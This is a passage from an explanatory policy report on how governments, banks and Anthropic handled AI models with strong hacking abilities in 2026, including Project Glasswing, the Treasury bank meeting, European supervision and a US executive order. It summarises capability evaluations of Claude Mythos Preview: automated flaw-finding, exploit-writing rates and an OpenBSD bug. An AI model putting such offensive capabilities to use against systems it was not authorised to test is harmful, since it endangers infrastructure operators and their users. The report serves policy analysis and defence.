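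The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Critics said this stretched a defence power into peacetime regulation. The CDDC researchers also doubted the order's legal basis, and thought the office that received the reports was not equipped to share them widely with other agencies. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty. The act's main powers expired that September, and Congress had not renewed them by 1 November.

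The remaining option was voluntary testing, under agreements OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. The testing continued after the Trump administration reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Egan and colleagues, both companies said it had helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards. xAI had also signed an agreement, but neither its published documentation for Grok 4 nor Google's for Gemini 2.5 mentioned sharing information with the government. CAISI could therefore learn of a capability jump early, but only from companies that chose to take part.

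CAISI was also small. It received between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, while its British counterpart was due $88 million for 2026. The highest salary in its parent agency's budget for AI evaluation was $164,000 a year, and OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing centre for AI threats, the AI-ISAC, to serve all infrastructure sectors. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a response from the technology industry's existing centre, IT-ISAC, recommended using the centres that sectors already had. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was no timeline for the new centre and that a draft memo was still going through the departments, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

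Any such centre would depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that share information about cyber threats. Like the Year 2000 disclosure law, it protects them from lawsuits and antitrust cases, and it exempts what they tell the government from freedom-of-information requests. The CDDC researchers had recommended it as a model for a law on capability reports.

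The 2015 law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it only temporarily. A further stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributed the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wanted any long renewal to include a provision on speech. Banks, utilities and other industries asked for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Without a long extension, companies can't be sure that the law's protection will still exist in a few months.

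CISA, which the CDDC researchers had wanted to lead the response to cyber capabilities, was short of staff. In February 2026, it and its parent department were working on a hiring drive to refill what Cybersecurity Dive called its "depleted ranks". The department had also disbanded the main council through which government and infrastructure companies planned together, and Andersen could not say when a replacement would be ready, according to CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*.

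The government had also not finished the incident-reporting rules that the Cyber Safety Review Board asked CISA in 2022 to speed up. ExecutiveGov reported that the administration had delayed them until May 2026. The rules will require infrastructure companies to report attacks within 72 hours, but will not require AI developers to report what their models can do.

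## April 2026: one developer withholds a model and chooses who gets it first

No rule specified whom Anthropic had to warn about Claude Mythos Preview, so the company decided for itself. It judged the model too dangerous for general release, chose which officials to brief and picked the organisations that would use it first. It announced the arrangement, called Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Outsiders already knew about the model because the company had accidentally exposed a draft blog post through a badly configured publishing system about two weeks earlier, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

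### What Anthropic found

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a simple method for finding security flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report with a demonstration if it succeeded. Each copy of the model got a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain a serious flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

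One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When data arrives over the internet with pieces missing, the receiving computer reports which pieces it has, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD did not check where a reported range began, so an attacker could give a starting number about two billion away from any real one. The arithmetic then overflowed, and the range appeared to start both before the gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly.

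The thousand runs on OpenBSD that uncovered this flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit a flaw once it had one. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave this as a main reason for limiting the release. In one test, researchers asked models to write exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. The exploits ran against that component alone, so an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other defences.

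A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand free software projects, with one attempt at each. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while the older models did not take complete control of any. This is a low rate, but an attacker can repeat the search and needs only one success. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

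The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning; Anthropic had not trained for it specifically. Competitors were pursuing the same improvements, so the company had good reason to expect a short lead.

### What outsiders could confirm

More than 99 percent of the flaws still had no patch in April, so Carlini and colleagues could not describe them and admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the hidden documents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate its code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, a hash shows only that some document exists. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that the company was withholding details and asking for trust,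 and he rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Independent tests support part of what Anthropic claimed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025, and it solved them 73 percent of the time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it also completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on a simulated company network, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second exercise on operational technology, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment.

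The most careful attempt to settle the argument was *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 percent range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

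The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. In June the total reached about 1,500, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because these organisations were also spending far more on the search, and Anthropic paid for much of it. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

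Results from curl, a free program for transferring data, supported the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity. curl is a hard test because it is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in discovery probably came mostly from fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

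### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), and four make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA). The others are two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), a bank (JPMorganChase) and a non-profit (the Linux Foundation). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

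Participants could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, including by testing finished programs without the source code and by simulating attacks on their own networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security organisations through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j.

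In return, partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45 days. For flaws it found itself, it kept the customary disclosure limit of 90 plus 45 days, after which it would replace each hash with the document it was made from.

Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in attack and defence. They included officials at CISA and at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether the government had accepted. The two sides were in court at the time because the administration had tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully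 autonomous weapons. A judge had temporarily blocked the label.

The briefings resembled the first step in the 2024 proposals for capability reporting. No clearinghouse existed to take the next step, so Anthropic drew up the list of defenders itself.

### Looser lists at other companies

OpenAI gave access to more organisations. According to Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) in *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, it offered qualifying defenders several levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, and argued for wide distribution with stronger safeguards at each level. Google had an unusual role in Project Glasswing because it competes with Anthropic. As a launch partner, it used Mythos Preview, and its cloud service was one of the ways other participants could access the model.

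A short list of users is easier to monitor, though a few outsiders still got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. Adding users reaches more defenders but depends on checking many more applicants. Anthropic moved in that direction in October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three levels, all of which include its Mythos models.

| Level | Intended for | User limit | Target for a decision |
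|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, most infrastructure operators, individual researchers | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Teams authorised to attack-test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

Glasswing members moved to the top level. Anthropic and the US government review new applications for that level together, according to the *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026). A company does not qualify just by running a power grid. Even the lowest level requires applicants to confirm that they have protections such as a second proof of identity at login, and the requirements become stricter on 15 December 2026. These requirements are sensible for a tool this dangerous, but the operators with the weakest security will find it hardest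 to qualify.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners' work on their own code seems to have gone well. Anthropic reported in May that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and a new Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. But Anthropic gave no total for how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had repaired, so outsiders can't measure the part of the project that probably did the most good.

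More is known about Anthropic's own search of open-source software. By May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were high or critical.

Maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than the model did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined flaws with both ratings in Anthropic's public ledger and found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. In April, contractors working for Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Maintainers are more likely to know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, though some may play down faults in their own work. Either way,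 the gap weakens the case that the model is good at identifying the flaws that matter.

Anthropic also publishes two counts of repairs, which do not match.

| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, in its case-by-case ledger | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the ledger to argue that the project had achieved only 15 more fixes in two months. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period. The ledger is probably less complete than the dashboard, since VulnCheck itself had traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic, more than twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed.

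The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in those two months. VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited for review, although some duplicates may be flaws that the model reported twice. If VulnCheck is right, attackers could be finding the flaws too, just as two groups independently found Heartbleed in 2014. So far VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442.

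On 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that, despite the many flaws its partners had found, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It started a programme to bring its models and engineers to the companies that protect industrial control systems. CrowdStrike and Hitachi joined, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also launched a free scanner that lets open-source maintainers request a search and check the results themselves.

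That removes a queue at Anthropic and shifts the work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor. Other projects will have more flaws left to find than curl does, but the share of valid reports at curl was still far below the share that Anthropic's outside reviewers had found.

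### Who should have been on the list

Anthropic argues for choosing large software makers because one repair in a widely used product protects everyone who uses it, which for the launch partners means billions of people. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* added that the scheme would help open-source maintainers, whose code is inside many of those products. Anthropic's argument is strongest for browsers and cloud services, where the maker can deliver the repair itself, and weaker for hospitals that have to test each patch on old equipment.

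David Mussington, who ran CISA's infrastructure security division until January 2024, thought the list was badly wrong. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he pointed out that it left out small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals, which have control systems exposed to attack and no specialist security staff. "Project Glasswing protects the protected," he wrote. All the launch partners were American, and none was a sector risk management agency. Mussington wanted those federal agencies to bring small operators into the programme.

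Anthropic partly addressed this on 2 June by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a regional hospital would affect far fewer. Such a hospital might benefit if the maker of its records system joined, but it would still depend on that company to find the flaw and on its own staff to install the patch.

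Mussington also proposed setting a trigger in advance, so that governments would start deploying defences once AI models could complete 4 of 7 steps in a realistic attack on industrial controls. Models averaged 1.3 steps at the time. Epoch AI noted in its June review that the version of Mythos Preview released to partners had since completed AISI's operational-technology exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed every attempt. If that exercise resembles the test Mussington had in mind, a model might have been able to meet his threshold almost as soon as he proposed it.

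### Managing access and promoting it

Most of the operators Mussington described have nobody who could run the model, so a place on the list would not have been enough. Ee and Kraprayoon based their Lawfare argument on this problem. In 2025 they had proposed small coalitions between AI developers and major software organisations, much like Project Glasswing. They now argued that keeping a capability from attackers only delays them, and that someone has to use the delay to build working defences for hospitals, utilities and ports.

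They divided the job into three parts. Governments would first decide whom to help, favouring essential services and suppliers that many sectors share. Developers, security companies and operators would then turn the model into tools that work in a real water plant or hospital, testing them on a digital copy of its systems before using them on the real ones. Finally, engineers would install the tools on site for organisations that cannot afford their own engineers. A US programme is already spending more than $40 million on the second part for hospitals.

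They conceded that restricting access has drawbacks even when it works. It delays the benefits of a new model for everyone else, and it divides organisations into those that have the best AI and those that don't. It also makes a developer's claims harder to check, because few outsiders can use the model. The same company can then describe a danger, offer the remedy and decide who may test either. Epoch AI's review shows that outsiders can partly check such claims using public benchmarks, but the review appeared two months after the launch.

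The main difficulty with their plan is that building and testing tools for hospitals takes much longer than the weeks for which Anthropic was clearly ahead. A programme that starts after a capability jump will therefore mostly help with the next jump.

### How the head start ended

In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had about six months before freely downloadable models caught up at finding bugs. As of 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public by the end of April. GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so attackers gained only part of the capability early.

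Mussington doubted that withholding one model could achieve much. He cited an April experiment called AgentFlow, in which researchers connected several copies of a mid-range, freely available model to look for flaws in Google's Chrome browser. They found ten that were previously unknown, two of them critical. This was a single experiment by skilled people, but it fits Epoch AI's conclusion that older models were already good at finding flaws.

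Anthropic also shortened its own head start. In its 2 June post, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its launch post. The US government soon ordered the company to suspend access. Whether such a release helps attackers depends on how well the safeguards hold, and Anthropic has kept them strict. In October its public models still blocked most cyber work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

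Under the 90-day limit, a maintainer who heard about a flaw on 7 April had until 6 July to repair it. GPT-5.5 came out within the first 30 days of that period, and Fable 5 came out almost four weeks before the deadline.

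## April to December 2026: how financial authorities warned the banks

Bank chiefs were the first infrastructure operators known to have received a US government warning about Mythos Preview. On Tuesday 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury's headquarters in Washington.

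### What is known about the meeting

Bloomberg broke the story two days later in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). It reported that the officials had summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was unable to attend. Reuters confirmed the meeting through its own sources in a report that Claims Journal carried as *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), and CNBC confirmed it separately. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then discussed it on Fox News. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also acknowledged it in her speech *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026).

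The meeting's date, place and guest list are well established, but its content is not, because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve published no account of it. Unnamed people told reporters that the officials wanted banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. Some of them told Bloomberg that Powell's presence signalled a concern for the whole financial system that was separate from the administration's legal fight with Anthropic. Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", whereas Anthropic had presented the decision as its own.

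Senior officials had no preset trigger for calling in the banks. Anthropic had briefed them before the announcement, and they judged the danger serious enough to call the banks in at short notice. Mueller (2026) later reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Bessent was concerned partly because of the danger to payment rails, the systems that carry money between banks.

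The meeting gave the banks almost no head start, because the public heard about the model the same day. It probably helped more by getting the attention of people who could immediately move money and staff to repairs.

### What the banks did with the model

JPMorgan was the only bank among Anthropic's named launch partners, though Bank of America had reportedly been part of the project from the start. Within a week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing the model, and administration officials were encouraging banks to use it to look for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In June, Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wrote in a letter that all five banks had said they had access. The letter did not list Wells Fargo, though Bessent and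 Powell had also summoned its chief executive.

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (13 May 2026) gives the fullest account of the banks' work. One source said the model was finding between several hundred and several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity. Banks were fixing some flaws within days when they might previously have left them for weeks, and some banks expected to take systems offline more often to make the repairs.

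Flaws with low ratings mattered because Mythos was good at combining them into a single attack. In an invented example, one flaw shows an outsider the usernames of a bank's staff, a second allows unlimited password guesses, and a third lets any employee's account open a payments file. A scanner might rate each flaw as minor, but together they could let an outsider open the file. A list of 1,000 minor flaws contains 499,500 pairs, far more than a security team can check by hand.

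Banks usually repair the flaws with the highest ratings first, but that order is unreliable because attackers can chain flaws together. In *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, several firms said they now gave more weight to the disruption a whole route of attack could cause. They also reported that experts discarded many of the models' findings, and that the genuine ones could still overwhelm the staff who repair and test systems.

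Reuters relied mostly on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment on the banks' findings. Outsiders cannot tell how much safer the banks became without a public count of flaws found and repaired. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said his team spent a weekend learning to use the model before looking for bugs.

### Why finance came first

American banking is concentrated enough that officials can reach much of it by contacting a few people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised 961 banks in September 2025, and only 54 had more than $10 billion in assets, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

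Supervisors could also follow up a warning during their regular examinations, which CISA can't do with private companies. Banks must report a serious computer incident within 36 hours of identifying it. The OCC and other bank regulators can also examine some of the banks' technology suppliers.

Finance also had a long-established information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC. In 2026 it published two documents, one on preparing for the use of AI to find flaws and one on what to expect from suppliers. The European Central Bank (ECB) referred the banks it supervises to both, so the advice reached banks outside the United States.

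Regular exercises also helped. The ECB had run a cyber-resilience stress test in 2024, so in 2026 it could tell banks to fix the weaknesses it had already found. British authorities run CBEST, a programme in which testers attack financial firms' systems much as real intruders would.

The April meeting came together quickly partly because many of the chief executives happened to be in Washington already for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks. Officials could not count on the same coincidence with the next model.

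### Where banking is fragile

The connections that make banks easy to warn can also spread a failure. If a large bank can't send payments, banks expecting the money may be unable to make their own payments. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes analysts at the International Monetary Fund who warned that extreme losses from a cyber incident could strain funding and raise doubts about whether banks were solvent.

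Many banks also rely on the same suppliers, so one flaw can expose all of them. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, pointed to "highly concentrated third-party service providers" in a letter reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. A repair by one of these suppliers reaches many banks at once. Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial industry, joined Project Glasswing in June.

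Kutler and Weldon cite an analysis by the consultancy Deloitte that describes bank technology as a patchwork of open-source components, suppliers' platforms, cloud services and tightly regulated transaction systems. Some of the software is so old that its maker no longer supports it, which makes flaws harder to fix. A bank that finds one may have no patch to install, and would then have to replace the system or protect it in other ways.

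Of the 961 banks that the OCC supervised, 695 were small, with less than $1 billion in assets. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, so the national total must be roughly 4,500. Reuters named the model's cost as one barrier for smaller banks, and one of its unnamed sources said they also lacked the computing power to use it. The large banks informally passed on some of what they found. In June, Waters asked six bank chiefs how they were sharing information about flaws and repairs with other institutions, and what contact they had had with FS-ISAC.

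### A proposal for rules

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argued that such meetings need a fixed procedure. His post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, set out a procedure that financial regulators and CISA would adopt as joint guidance, which is quicker than making a formal rule.

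| Element | Shah's proposal | The April meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A credible assessment that a model far exceeds earlier ones; evidence that it works on software supervised firms use; existing channels judged inadequate | No published conditions |
| Attendance | The chief executives, in person, of systemically important financial firms and major energy and health organisations | Five bank chiefs |
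| Record | A confidential written summary for those who attended, by a set date | No published record |
| Duties afterwards | Pass the summary to the board's risk committee, document a response and update the firm's risk assessment | None announced |

Officials would not have to call a meeting if the conditions were met, and they could call one in other circumstances. Shah wants firms to know roughly what to expect.

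His main concern is legal. If one of the banks later suffers a serious attack, a court may have to decide, without an official record, what its chief executive learned on 7 April. He identifies three ways the lack of a record could hurt a bank.

Delaware company law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks and respond to warning signs. The *Caremark* and *Marchand* cases established that directors can be personally liable for a sustained failure to do so. Shah argues that a warning from the Treasury secretary could be such a sign. That is plausible, but it would be hard to accuse a bank of ignoring the warning if it spent the following weeks searching its systems and making repairs. The argument is stronger against a bank that attended the meeting and did little.

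A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to disclose material cyber risks and explain how their boards oversee them. Shah fears investors could say a bank's filings left out what its chief executive had heard at the meeting. But Anthropic announced the general danger the same day, so investors already knew about it. A bank's own list of unfixed flaws seems more likely to cause a disclosure problem than the meeting does.

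The last ground is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair practices. In the *Wyndham* case, a court let the commission apply it to poor computer security. Shah reasons that a bank's security could look unreasonable if the bank had ignored a warning from top officials. This is his weakest argument, because the act excludes banks from the commission's enforcement and leaves them to their own regulators. Shah notes that a private plaintiff could still use the same reasoning.

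Regulators have reasons to prefer informal meetings. Lawyers can demand written records in court, and a record can become a precedent that limits what officials do next time. In June, sources told Reuters that AI was moving faster than regulators could learn and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). Bowman has also argued for flexible supervision.

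Technical requirements can go out of date if they are fixed too early, but that is a poor reason not to write down what officials told banks on a particular day. Shah answers the worry about discretion by arguing that banks' lawyers will produce their own versions of the warning anyway, and that regulators can't correct versions they never see. Outside lawyers did interpret the meeting quickly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) came out eight days later and discussed the risks for all companies.

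Confidentiality is a harder problem than Shah allows. He relies on the bank examination privilege, which protects communications between banks and their supervisors. He also wants hospital groups and power companies to attend, but the privilege may not cover them, and financial regulators have no obvious power to make them come.

A short written summary still seems worth having, mainly because regulators could remove anything sensitive and send the rest through FS-ISAC to the thousands of banks that were not invited. Shah's version would go only to those who attended, which would leave the small banks no better informed.

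### What supervisors asked for

The ECB set the clearest deadline. Claudia Buch, chair of its supervisory board, wrote to the heads of the large banks it supervises on 7 July and required an action plan by 31 October (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Each plan had to assign responsibilities, money and dates. The most urgent work was to patch faster and in larger volumes, starting with systems exposed to the internet, and to check whether suppliers could keep up. The requirement also applied to the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026).

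Buch told banks to assume that attackers would get past their outer defences. She suggested exercises simulating many rapid attacks or the failure of a cloud service. To free staff for repairs, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027. This is an easy way for a supervisor to help, since the same specialists often answer its questions and fix the systems.

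The deadline was only for a plan; repairs would come later. By 31 October, GPT-5.5 had been publicly available for six months. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole EU financial system, had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

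British authorities relied on existing rules. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms to find, rank and repair flaws faster, using automation where appropriate, and to plan for unsupported systems. Neither this statement nor the ECB's letter set a deadline for installing patches. A fixed deadline would be easy to check but could push a bank to install an untested patch on a payment system. In June an industry group that works with the British authorities advised firms to decide in advance how much service disruption they would accept for a faster repair, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes guidance for firms using frontier AI systems* (2026).

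On 17 April, ten days after the Treasury meeting, the three US federal bank regulators revised their guidance on the models banks use but excluded generative AI. Bowman explained that new technology might need a different approach. At the end of May the regulators still had no formal expectations for AI's effect on cyber risk, as Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. By October they were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI, whether they had AI agents in their defences and whether they could control those agents, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

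Banks also worried about the security of the information they handed over. On 16 July the Federal Reserve (2026) and the other two agencies promised to tell banks within 72 hours if a breach exposed confidential supervisory information. Banks can't enforce that promise, though they are bound by a 36-hour reporting rule themselves. The same day, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting security flaws to the Treasury's new clearinghouse could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Companies had raised the same fear before the Year 2000 disclosure law.

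### Access and coordination across borders

Supervisors elsewhere were asking banks to prepare for a model that most banks couldn't use. In late May the ECB called in euro-area banks to discuss the threat, while talks between the EU and Anthropic about access had reportedly stalled, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*. Bailey said at the end of May that British banks had not yet arranged access either. He argued that national approaches could not be enough because banks were so heavily connected.

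Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August, he called on governments to support the safe release of frontier models as a priority (FSB, 2026). Bank supervisors can't do this themselves because they regulate banks, not AI developers. The FSB said it was still considering what steps it could take.

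Other authorities issued their own warnings. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives three days after the Treasury meeting. South Africa's Prudential Authority (2026) wrote to its financial sector on 24 April. Australia's prudential regulator told banks, insurers and pension funds that their governance and resilience were falling behind their use of AI, according to RegTech Analyst's *APRA calls for better AI risk management in finance*. The regulator's letter followed a review of firms' own use of AI, so it was broader than a warning about attackers. Singapore's national cyber agency published an advisory on frontier models, and the ECB recommended the advisory to its banks.

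By autumn the authorities were paying more attention to recovery. Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, and that an executive at a large European bank feared major damage within six months. According to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026), the FCA received more reports of cyber incidents in October than in any other month of the previous year and a half. In November British regulators published draft guidance on how their existing rules apply to cyber security. Also in November, US regulators gave the industry another month to comment on their guidance about suppliers, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported.

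## June to December 2026: the United States sets a review threshold for models

Executive Order 14409 addressed the release of new models, which bank supervisors could not control. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 set up a voluntary government review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and developers began to doubt that the review was voluntary.

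### What section 3 provides

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks, one of which was to build a classified benchmark of what a model can do in a cyberattack and set a threshold on it. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others.

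The order doesn't include the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order based its threshold on the amount of computing used in training. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* explains how a model can become dangerous without crossing such a limit. Developers can arrange their training to stay under it, better algorithms can achieve the same results with less computing, and a little extra training at the end can change what a model can do. A test of hacking ability avoids these problems, but a developer can't know in advance whether its model will cross a secret threshold.

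The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies and, if it does, give the government early access. The developer and the government can then choose together which trusted partners will also get the model early, a choice Anthropic had made alone in April. The order states that early access should strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but it contains no criteria for choosing partners.

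In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, but Liu thought the delay manageable because these centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

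Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This assurance is limited, because the clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws. An article in Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system through this order anyway, because the order did not invoke a statute that would allow one.

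### Thirty days for the government

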